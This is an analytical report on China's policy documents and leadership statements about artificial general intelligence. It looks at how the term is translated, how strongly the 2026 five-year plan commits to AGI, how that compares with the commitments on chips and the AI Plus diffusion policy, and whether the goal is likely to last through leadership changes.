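# China's national policy commitments to artificial general intelligence and their durability

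## What a national commitment to AGI means and who makes policy in China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies in the United States and China say they aim to build it. It also entered Chinese state planning in March 2026, when the National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted the fifteenth five-year plan for the economy and society, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The government undertakes, in half a sentence of the plan, to explore paths towards "general AI". Most of the plan's other AI content is about spreading existing systems through industry, public services and government. This report examines what the half-sentence commits China to and whether the commitment will last when leaders change or money runs short.

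### One Chinese term, two readings

The phrase in the plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose. Together they can mean AGI in the strong sense just given or, more modestly, AI that handles many kinds of task where older systems handled one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), from the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts both "artificial general intelligence" and "general artificial intelligence" as translations, but warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI". The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses to the plan, prefers "general-purpose". In Costigan's reading, the term describes the range of uses the tool has, whereas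 American definitions typically compare the system with a human mind.

The fullest treatment of the term is an older report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). Hannas, Chang and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents that contain the term and concluded that it fits a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it, or exceed it in some or all domains. Part of their argument is about word order. In English, "general" modifies "intelligence", and "general intelligence" is a concept from human psychology, so the phrase implies a comparison with humans. In Chinese, "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a unit, which doesn't imply that comparison. A Chinese form that copies the English order exists, but they found it far less common.

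Word order is weak evidence of what officials mean, and the CSET team allowed that China may have arrived at its word order without thinking about it. The team's own usage has also changed. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "general artificial intelligence" to mean the hypothesised state in which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks, which is close to the strong sense.

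Usage inside China is similarly divided. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, set out the evidence in 2025 as a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic. In its account, company heads mean the strong version. Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek calls AGI "our destination", and Eddie Wu of Alibaba describes it as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. The Party press has used the term in a weaker sense. A couple of months after the Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, first used it in 2023, an article in *People's Daily* explained it by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do several things. The term alone therefore shows only an interest in broadly capable AI. To infer an interest in human-level AI, a reader needs more evidence from the same document, such as a comparison with human abilities or a research agenda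 that goes beyond today's models.

### AI, general-purpose models and AGI

There is little doubt that China is committed to AI in general. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The main policy is AI Plus, a national effort to spread AI through industry, services and government. A government could pursue all of this without any view on AGI, because adopting existing technology, which economists call diffusion, is useful even if models never improve again.

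General-purpose models are a narrower matter. These are large models of the kind DeepSeek and Alibaba build, which can write, translate, program and answer questions without separate training for each job. The plan provides for developing them in parallel with models for particular industries. They are the easiest to confuse with AGI, because the Chinese term for "general-purpose large model" uses the same adjective as the term for AGI. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate general-purpose and industry-specific large models. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published that October, took this as a sign that AGI was now part of the operating system of national industrial strategy, although the passage it quotes is about large models in manufacturing.

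Jamestown makes a better argument, that diffusion and frontier research reinforce each other. Deployment brings in revenue and political legitimacy, which sustain the search for breakthroughs. If so, a policy full of factory applications is not evidence against an AGI goal. That seems right, though such a policy is not evidence for one either.

A commitment to AGI itself would mean directing resources towards human-level AI because leaders think it is attainable and want it for its own sake. ChinaTalk suggested that the outward signs would be the state or major investors radically centralising resources and a change in their public tone. The Party uses the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating state, research and company resources on one strategic technology. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no sign that leaders had applied this system to AGI.

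Commitment to AGI is separate from the ability to build it. A state may want AGI and lack the chips, or a private company may build it without any instruction from the state. The evidence makes commitment and ability hard to distinguish. At the time of ChinaTalk's essay, nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 AI chips, as American companies were. The essay's believer blamed US export controls. Its sceptic replied that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024 alone, scattered over small and often idle clusters, and concluded that China lacked conviction. The absence of large clusters fits both explanations, so a better test would be what Chinese buyers do with chips when supply eases.

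### What makes a commitment, and what makes it last

A commitment, as distinct from an aspiration, is a stated goal backed by resources, a responsible body and some consequences for abandoning it. AI Plus meets most of this definition, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and a named agency leading its implementation. The half-sentence on AGI in the five-year plan states a goal but gives no date, funding or responsible body. The goal itself is tentative. The consultancy Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats the verb "explore" as a hedge, which may mean that Beijing doubts whether scaling up current models is the only route, or that it does not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. aisafetychina likewise sees neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any single path. Costigan notes that AGI is in the five-year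 plan but not in the same month's government work report, in which the premier set out the tasks for 2026.

How hard a goal is to abandon gets less attention than its funding, though it probably matters more for how long the goal survives. A goal becomes harder to abandon as the state hires staff, founds institutes, promotes officials for results and ties a leader's name to a target. A promise to explore creates almost no such difficulty, since nobody could point to the day the government broke it. It is also easy to keep, because the phrase could reappear in documents for a decade without anyone doing much about it.

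Policy momentum is a run of documents, meetings and pledges that point the same way. Durability is the survival of a goal, its budget and its institutions after leaders or funding conditions change. Observers can see momentum within months, but they can judge durability only after such a change. ChinaTalk thought momentum was building after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, but was unsure how long it could continue. The Politburo's 2023 statement and the 2026 plan both fall within Xi Jinping's third term as head of state, so the AGI goal has not yet had to survive a change of top leader.

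### Who decides and who carries out

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and many of the same people serve in both. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan maps the bodies that deal with AI and places real political power with the Party. The Party exercises that power through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations.

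The Party congress is formally the highest body in the Party. It meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which gathers in full sessions called plenums. According to People's Daily Online's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the four-day plenum in October 2026. A body that large cannot run a government in such short meetings, so the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, both under Xi, set political priorities between plenums.

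The Party has a dedicated organ for science, the Central Science and Technology Commission. It dates from the reorganisation of March 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, which reported a year later that Ding Xuexiang was its head. Ding is both a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and executive vice-premier, so his post links the Party and government hierarchies at a high level. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's office. According to MacroPolo (2024), the commission sets the strategic agenda, with Ding largely deciding the priorities, and the ministry uses its specialists to carry it out.

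On the state side, the State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issued both of the major national AI programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the detailed AI Plus policy of August 2025. The National People's Congress meets each March to hear the premier's work report and, every fifth year, to adopt the new five-year plan. By then the Party has settled the direction. The Central Committee outlined the fifteenth plan in October 2025, five months before the legislature voted, in a document CSET has translated as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*.

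Below the State Council the work divides among ministries and agencies:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner, with considerable power over funding. It leads the implementation of AI Plus.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises on the long-term course of research and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial applications and much of the work on technical standards.
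- The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most binding AI rules, and can hold up the public release of a model.

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across government. Nobody announced this role, and outsiders cannot see clearly how it works or how these agencies settle most of their disputes over authority. The NDRC and the industry ministry have the most control over diffusion, while the science ministry and the Party commission above it oversee long-range research. A serious AGI programme would therefore probably appear first under the science ministry or the commission, or in a new body created for it.

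Provincial and city governments also make policy. They must submit their development plans to the NDRC for alignment with the national plan, but they control their own land, subsidies and investment funds. Some acted early. Beijing's city government, for example, issued measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, almost three years before the term appeared in the national plan.

### Which documents carry weight

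Chinese policy documents differ greatly in authority, and a phrase in a city notice is weak evidence of what the Politburo intends. There is no official ranking for this purpose, but a rough order, from highest to lowest, is as follows.

| Document | Issued by | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Congress reports; Central Committee decisions and proposals | Party congress, Central Committee | Overall direction, which state bodies must follow |
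| Five-year plan | National People's Congress | National priorities for five years |
| National plans and "opinions" for one field, such as AI Plus | State Council | Targets and tasks in that field |
| Annual work report | Premier, to the National People's Congress | Tasks for the coming year |
| Ministry plans, notices and rules | Ministries and agencies | Projects, standards, calls for funding |
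| Local plans and measures | Provinces and cities | Local money, land and subsidies |

The five-year plan is officially titled an "outline", which misleads many foreign readers. The outline is the longest and most authoritative version of the plan, as CSET explains in the introduction to its translation of the previous one. Leaders' speeches and readouts, the official summaries of leaders' meetings, are hard to place in any such table. A Politburo readout carries more political weight than any ministry document, but it usually has no budget or timetable. Articles in the Party press rank lower still, though they help show how officials should understand a new phrase.

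Higher-level policy documents tend to be less detailed. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, called the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics", and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society observed that five-year plans long ago turned into high-level guidance. They still have force, however. Under the new plan's chapters on implementation, central government money goes first to the major tasks, policies and projects that the plan identifies, and lower-level plans must conform to it. The government also assigns particular bodies responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in areas such as public services and environmental protection, but for industrial development it undertakes only to create favourable conditions. Exploring paths to AGI looks much closer to industrial development. Officials can cite the plan to support funding such work, but it does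 not require them to fund it.

### Two calendars

The Communist Party's Central Committee issued its proposal for the plan in October 2025, the National People's Congress voted on the plan in March 2026, and the plan ends in 2030. The government issues annual plans and conducts a mid-term evaluation, which goes to the Congress's standing committee after the Party leadership approves it. The plan can change before it expires. The State Council would draft the adjustment, the Central Committee would approve it, and the standing committee would then examine it.

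According to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026), the next Party congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, and the selection of delegates has begun. The congress will elect a new Central Committee, which will choose a new Politburo. By custom, a new State Council line-up follows at the legislature's session the next March. The five-year plan will be less than two years old when the congress opens, so officials chosen in 2027 and 2028 will carry out most of it. The mid-term evaluation, due around 2028, will give them an early chance to strengthen the line on AGI, leave it as it is or let it lapse.

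## What the national planning documents say about AGI

### How a line in the plan reaches budgets and careers

The five-year plan of March 2026 is the first to be backed by a statute. The National People's Congress passed the National Development Planning Law on 12 March, the same day it approved the plan. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law formalises the existing sequence of Party recommendations, State Council draft and legislative vote. The process also includes public comment, and a month-long online consultation on this plan drew more than 3.11 million responses. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the law defines a "national development plan" as the five-year plan, with any long-term goals attached to it. Under that definition, the two main AI policies, which the State Council issued on its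 own authority in 2017 and 2025, fall outside the law. An AI goal therefore gains some legal standing when it is moved into the five-year plan.

After the vote, the central government writes plans for particular fields and regions, and annual plans that carry the five-year tasks forward. Provinces and cities write their own. Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, adopted national wording quickly. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its AI plan for the same five years, came out on 31 July, less than five months after the national vote. It cites the national plans and the city's own general plan as its basis. It repeats a national 2030 target of more than 90% uptake of AI devices and agents, and adds a local target of an AI core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

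Officials have personal reasons to act on the plan. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's full English translation, requires every region and department to include its progress on the plan in its reports to the Central Committee. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, calls the process "call-and-response". Leaders signal that a technology matters, and officials who visibly act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the 2017 AI plan, for instance, the Party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were individually wasteful but together sped up the industry.

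The new law may narrow this freedom. The consultancy China Policy, in *Two Sessions* (2026), reads the law as an attempt to pull discretion back to Beijing by confining local pilots to limits that the centre sets in advance and penalising officials who fail to carry out the plan. It also finds that the link between planning and budgeting is underdeveloped, and that the rules on holding officials to account for unauthorised changes are too vague to have much effect. Even goals that the plan favours therefore depend on each year's budget for funding.

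The same analysis profiles Zhou Li'an, a Peking University economist who studies promotion contests among officials. When superiors judge by simple numbers, officials work hard on whatever is measured and neglect the rest. If that holds for AI, a mayor will give much more attention to a goal with a number attached than to one without, however grand the latter sounds. Small differences of wording in the national documents are therefore worth examining closely.

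### The disputed phrase of 2017

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set goals for China in three stages. The country was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage also had targets for industry size, and by 2030 the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion. The larger figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the NDRC projected that AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, as aisafetychina reports.

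The term 通用人工智能 appears in a box of research topics in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, at the end of an entry on learning from large data sets. It is part of the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". In a Jamestown Foundation article on AGI in Beijing's strategy, Matthew Johnson translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He takes it to show that the State Council had made generalisable intelligence a research target as early as 2017.

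Johnson's version is better on one detail, since 数学 means mathematics and "data models" looks like a mistake. The main disagreement is about what *tongyong*, "general", modifies. Chinese grammar allows it to modify either "artificial intelligence", which gives mathematical models of general AI, or everything after it, which gives general-purpose mathematical models for use in AI.

The surrounding text supports the modest reading. The neighbouring topics in the entry are working methods, such as reasoning from data and making decisions with incomplete information. A few lines later, the box lists "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms", where "common" almost certainly means widely usable. The goals for 2030 name brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence as areas for major breakthroughs, but not general AI. Johnson's article is inconsistent here, because it quotes the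 phrase but later states that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能. The two statements are compatible only if the 2017 phrase does not name AGI as a goal, which the DigiChina translation more or less implies.

Johnson could have made more of another passage in the 2017 plan, where the State Council asks for research on hybrid intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Unlike the disputed phrase, this passage makes an explicit comparison with people, although it concerns humans and machines working together. Johnson does cite a call for AI with strong "generalization capabilities", but in machine learning generalisation normally means handling data that was not used in training, which even a program that only recognises faces must do. The 2017 plan sets out wide research ambitions, some of them at or above human level,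 but does not set a goal of building AGI.

In the 2026 DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, one of the 2017 translators, rendered the same characters in the new five-year plan as "artificial general intelligence". The change is defensible because the term stands alone in the new sentence as the thing to develop, without the grammatical ambiguity of 2017. This does not settle whether the term means human-level AI.

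### The fourteenth plan and the AI Plus opinions

AI had a smaller part in the fourteenth five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, which listed it among other important technologies. The drafters wrote the plan before the American chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT, and Triolo describes their approach as a familiar one of modernisation and industrial upgrading. According to aisafetychina, the fourteenth plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the fifteenth focuses on putting it to productive use. The term AGI entered the five-year plan just as the plan's AI content was shifting from research to application, which matters for any claim that AGI has become steadily more central.

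The policy that set this direction is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), known as the AI Plus opinions. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, and sets milestones for three years:

- By 2027, the uptake of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%, and AI should be broadly integrated into all six fields.
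- By 2030, uptake should exceed 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. No figure goes with this.

The percentage targets are loosely defined in the Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). The measure is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, the rate of uptake of new-generation smart terminals, agents and other such applications. CSET's English version omits "and other such applications", the phrase that makes the category open-ended. In the passage that sets the targets, the State Council does not explain what the 70% is a share of (it could be people, households, companies or devices sold) or what makes a phone "new-generation". Sheehan observes that planners often write such targets too vaguely for anyone to measure, and argues that this does little harm to the policy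 because the targets exist mainly to send a signal.

Sheehan also notes that the State Council does not present AGI as the cause of the changes it expects and pays relatively little attention to frontier AI. The document is about what officials and companies can do with roughly the AI they already have.

### The AGI sentence of 2026

The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces the Chinese sentence. In the first half, the government commits to encouraging innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle text, images and sound together), agents, robots and other embodied systems, and swarm intelligence. The second half is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general artificial intelligence development paths". EUCLERA translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", so the translation sounds slightly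 more determined than the original.

Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. If that is correct, the Central Committee's October 2025 proposal did not mention AGI, and the term was added while the State Council was turning the proposal into a plan. The Party leadership accepted the term but had not asked for it in its published instructions.

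The plan's promise to "explore" paths to general AI is a weak commitment, both because it covers only the paths and because of how the plan uses "explore" elsewhere. In EUCLERA's translation, the government also promises to explore offshore computing facilities, prize money as a way of funding research, rules on who owns the output of AI systems, and "sandbox" regulation, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. It is interested in all of these but has not decided what to do. Where it has decided, the plan uses "build", "implement" and "accelerate". Even the section with the AGI sentence opens with a promise to accelerate breakthroughs in basic AI theory.

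The plan's sentence on AGI is in chapter 12, section 2, on models and algorithms, within the part on "Digital China". AGI does not appear in the chapter of main objectives or in chapter 5's list of future industries, which includes embodied AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Chapter 8, on science and technology, has a box of frontier breakthroughs whose AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design, interpretability, decision-making and the governance of data, but not AGI.

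None of the plan's 20 headline indicators, eight of which are binding, is about AI. The closest are growth in research spending of more than 7% a year and a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP. Both are "anticipatory", which means that the government expects them to be met but does not bind officials to meet them. The plan gives numbers for digital equipment, such as 500,000 base stations for the next stage of 5G, but none for computing power or model capabilities. It does call for a system to evaluate model capabilities, which could later provide a way to measure progress. The only deadline for exploring AGI is the end of the plan in 2030.

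The sentence on AGI specifies neither a responsible body nor a budget. The government's most relevant commitment elsewhere is to conduct feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which an attempt to reach AGI by scaling up models would need.

So the sentence fails every test of a firm commitment, but another line in the plan does better on some of them. In the same box of frontier breakthroughs, under brain science, the government undertakes to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a much stronger verb than "explore", and the box lists things the state wants scientists to achieve. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, describes the AGI sentence as the closest the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but in the English wording the brain-science line is at least as close. That line also has no date, funding amount or named institution. The translation adds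 "actively" elsewhere, so its use of "general intelligence" may be unreliable too. Even so, brain-inspired projects are probably worth following as closely as large models for anyone looking for state money behind AGI research.

The forum post draws a harsher conclusion from how little space AGI gets in a 140-page document, arguing that the drafters probably do not really understand what AGI means. The entry on nuclear fusion makes this explanation less convincing. Fusion is also unproven, yet the drafters listed the tritium fuel cycle, tests of materials under radiation and experiments with burning plasma. They could have asked specialists for similar detail on AGI. The lack of such detail suggests either that they chose to stay general or that the specialists disagreed about how to reach AGI.

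### The same tests on chips and AI Plus

Applying the same test to two better-established goals helps show whether any policy can pass it. The language on semiconductors is almost military. The relevant section, at the start of chapter 8, is titled "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies" in EUCLERA's translation. In it the government promises "extraordinary measures" ("unconventional" in EUCLERA's version) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other technologies. The section also lists mechanisms such as open contests for research projects and special arrangements for moving skilled people to major tasks. A separate box entry details the work on chips, including better production on older manufacturing lines, high-performance processors and dense memory.

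The plan does not define "extraordinary measures". Trivium China found a partial definition in an article that *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, published alongside the plan. The article describes a change in thinking, organisation and policy tools, and cites the American and European chips acts as examples of governments using legislation, large subsidies and localisation requirements. Trivium interprets this as permission for officials to move faster and use more tools. It adds that none of the documents from the March session explicitly calls for a large new subsidy programme.

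AI Plus has its own chapter, which opens with a promise to "fully implement" it, and a box with a heading for each of the six fields. Trivium reports that the government has already added AI-powered devices to its consumer subsidy schemes for 2026, which should raise the uptake of smart terminals, part of the 2027 target.

| Test | AGI | Chips | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Explore | Achieve decisive breakthroughs | Fully implement |
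| Place in the plan | Half a sentence on algorithms | First section of a chapter, and a box entry | A chapter and a box |
| Target | None | No figure for chips alone | Uptake above 70%, then 90%, from the 2025 opinions |
| Deadline | End of the plan | End of the plan | 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| Responsible body | None named | None named | NDRC |
| Money | None named | No sum, but a call for wider policy tools | No sum, but subsidies for AI devices |

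The chip column is the useful comparison because it looks much like the AGI column on target, deadline and responsible body, yet few doubt that Beijing is serious about chips. Triolo remarks that the new plan has no single headline target for semiconductors and aims to strengthen everything around them. The nearest figure came later and covers chips together with five other emerging industries. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), an NDRC official expects the six industries' combined output to grow from nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 trillion by 2030.

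A missing number is therefore poor evidence that a commitment is missing. The text commits more firmly to chips than to AGI because it uses stronger verbs for chips, gives more detail, and repeats the goal in several chapters with some means of pursuing it. The drafters left the AI Plus uptake targets out of the plan's 20 headline indicators, so even the most concrete AI policy in China does not bind officials as the targets for clean air and grain do.

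### Two readings of the record

Johnson and the more cautious analysts have mostly read the same texts. Johnson's article, published in October 2025, before the new plan, describes AGI moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one. It cites the 2017 phrase, Xi Jinping's calls for frontier breakthroughs, a series of local AGI programmes and the AI Plus opinions. Johnson concludes from the opinions' targets for agents, plans for large scientific models and encouragement of "AI-native" companies that the State Council had made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation.

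That last step is hard to accept, because an agent that books travel or checks invoices is not AGI, and China could meet a target for how many people use such agents without any progress towards human-level AI. Most of the chain has the same weakness, since each link shows an interest in advanced AI and the term AGI is Johnson's. Johnson was right about the direction in one respect, as the term appeared in the five-year plan five months later. Johnson also expected more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. That forecast has done less well so far, because targets for agents already existed and the new plan has none for the other two.

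Trivium China and Concordia AI, the publisher of aisafetychina, give most weight to the verb in the AGI clause and the text around it. Concordia adds that many formulations in the plan repeat the AI Plus opinions almost word for word. This is good evidence of continuity because it shows that the drafters worked from that earlier document. The AGI clause is the main new element in a text largely taken from a policy on AI diffusion. Costigan thinks the clause is still useful in practice because it signals to companies such as DeepSeek that they may talk about AGI and work on it, while the rest of the plan signals that the government does not want the whole industry to pursue it.

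Sheehan reports that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz have asked whether the published documents' emphasis on applications hides a real focus on AGI. Sheehan does not rule this out, but notes that China's money, chips, talent and official attention for AI are all scarce, and that AI Plus will be the Party's largest effort to mobilise them. If leaders wanted those resources for AGI, using a national campaign as cover would divert them to factories and clinics.

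The documents alone better support the cautious reading. Johnson's case would be much stronger if the next science or computing plans assigned an institution or a budget line to the AGI clause, or if the feasibility studies for very large clusters led to construction.

### How far AI Plus had got by late 2026

Officials report rapid progress in AI adoption. By November 2026, China had more than 10,000 advanced smart factories using AI for tasks such as inspecting products and diagnosing faults, according to NDRC official Wang Ruomeng, quoted in China Daily. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on 1 December, reports more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI applications. It also gives the most quoted number, the NDRC's figure of more than 80% for the overall penetration of AI in China's key industries.

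The NDRC's 80% figure and the AI Plus target of 70% by 2027 measure different things, so the NDRC figure does not show that the target was met a year early. The target covers the uptake of new-generation devices, agents and similar applications, while the NDRC figure covers AI of any kind in a set of key industries, which Xinhua does not list. A steelworks that has used image recognition to find surface defects since 2019 could count towards the 80% without using any agents. Xinhua also does not say whether the NDRC counted companies, factories or whole industries, or how much AI a company must use to qualify. Uptake as the 2027 target defines it could therefore be well above 70% or well below it.

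Other remarks in the same reports suggest that AI use is still shallow in places. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that manufacturers struggle to deploy AI at scale because of strict demands on data and reliability, varied production settings and cost. Yang did not regard the limits of large models as the main obstacle. If Yang is right, better models would do little to help meet the AI Plus targets in manufacturing, and the officials responsible for those targets would have little reason of their own to press for AGI.

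## What top leaders' meetings start and what they leave undecided

A push for AGI would probably have to come from the leaders above the officials who run AI Plus. The Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, in one sentence of a readout about the economy. Xi Jinping has since spoken about AI at length several times, but he did not use the term in his two speeches of July 2026, one to China's scientists and one to an international AI conference.

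### What each kind of meeting can settle

Regular Politburo meetings carry the most authority, because members use them to agree on priorities that the rest of the Party and the government must follow. Several of these meetings each year deal with the economy. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Politburo Makes Boosting Domestic Demand Top Goal in 2026* (2025), the members made stronger domestic demand the main economic priority for 2026.

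At a Politburo study session, the same people hear an outside expert lecture on one subject, discuss it and listen to a speech by Xi. A translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) explains that sessions take place roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting. Paul Triolo, in a DigiChina forum on the AI session of April 2025, writes that the sessions inform senior leaders and let Xi signal preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. They do not set budgets or pass rules. The choice of subject also suggests what leaders consider important. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) puts technology's share of the current Politburo's sessions at roughly a quarter, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

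National science conferences bring together the people who would do the work. About 4,300 people attended the July 2026 conference, including members of the Central Science and Technology Commission, provincial officials and members of the two national academies, according to Hubei Daily (2026), which printed Xi's speech in full. Xi said he attends these conferences to mobilise the Party and society in support of science. The People's Publishing House issued the speech as a booklet within a week, Xinhua reported in *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026).

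Symposiums with company founders settle the least. Leaders hear from business and state media publicise the guest list, but the officials present leave without instructions. Public speeches are harder to rank, because although Chinese officials have to take note of whatever Xi says, he may be speaking mainly to foreigners at an international event. Other leaders' speeches pose the same difficulty. In early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The remark is compatible with both views in ChinaTalk's staged debate, where the sceptic takes it as evidence that China is not racing towards AGI and the believer dismisses it as reassurance for American policymakers.

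### The sentence of April 2023

The Politburo made its statement on AGI at its regular quarterly review of the economy and society, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Jiang and Feng's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. In one sentence, it called on officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence), to create an environment for innovation and to attach importance to preventing risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives the Chinese text.

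The main verb, 重视, means to treat something as important. It is more supportive than "explore" in the 2026 plan but commits officials to less, since they can treat something as important without taking any specific action. The Politburo also used the verb for risk. Earlier that month, the Cyberspace Administration had drafted rules that would require developers to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before release. Officials who wanted to promote the new models and those who wanted to restrain them could therefore both cite the Politburo.

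The Party press then explained the phrase. According to ChinaTalk, the *People's Daily* article that contrasted specialised AI with AI for several kinds of task referred directly to the Politburo meeting and described general AI as still in its "early stages". The article is probably the 26 June 2023 commentary covered in The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). That commentary predicted that general AI would become an important force in industrial change and would benefit office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology.

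An explanation like this narrows the phrase in two ways. The definition requires only that a system can do several things, so the system doesn't have to match human ability. The examples then show provincial officials what kind of project is acceptable. After June 2023, an official could respond to the Politburo's call with a large model for weather forecasting, and nobody could object that it fell short of human intelligence.

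Newspaper explanations are not binding, however, and they differ. Heide quotes the state-run *Economic Daily*, which also cited the Politburo and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". An office assistant does not need autonomy or creativity, though this definition does not mention human level either. In February 2025 *People's Daily* itself printed a much more ambitious account, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which Gao presented as a guide to Xi's statements on AI. According to ChinaTalk, Gao, a computer scientist who heads the Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was in a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" usually means AI with the full range of human intelligence.

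Gao's article is the best evidence that the narrow reading never became compulsory. It is weaker evidence of what the Politburo meant two years earlier, because Gao runs a large AI laboratory and has an obvious interest in the ambitious reading. Beijing's city government acted before *People's Daily* chose a reading. Heide notes that it published two documents on general AI in the weeks after the meeting. They covered both readings, dealing mostly with computing power and data for large models but also calling for research on other routes to general AI.

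### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council issued its AI plan. Xi called for the "healthy development" of AI and wanted it to be safe, reliable and controllable. The second session, on 25 April 2025, came a few months after DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention and more than two years into the American chip controls.

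In 2025, Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, more computing infrastructure, AI education at every level, and help for developing countries. He also invoked the whole-nation system. The Chinese text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes an admission that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's English version omits that sentence, which makes Xi sound a little more satisfied with progress than he does in the original.

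Helen Toner of CSET, in the DigiChina forum, was struck by how little the message had changed since earlier years. The readout did not mention large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The choice of lecturer also suggested little change, since Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University is known for work on computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of the field. The Politburo had mentioned general AI in 2023, so its members knew the term by 2025, but the drafters left it out of the readout.

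The language on risk was new. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note that safety got a whole paragraph in the readout, whereas it often gets a sentence or two in readouts at this level. They add that Xi did not name a specific technology or danger, so it is unclear whether his concern extended to systems near human level. Triolo sees the passage on chips and software as a direct response to American policy.

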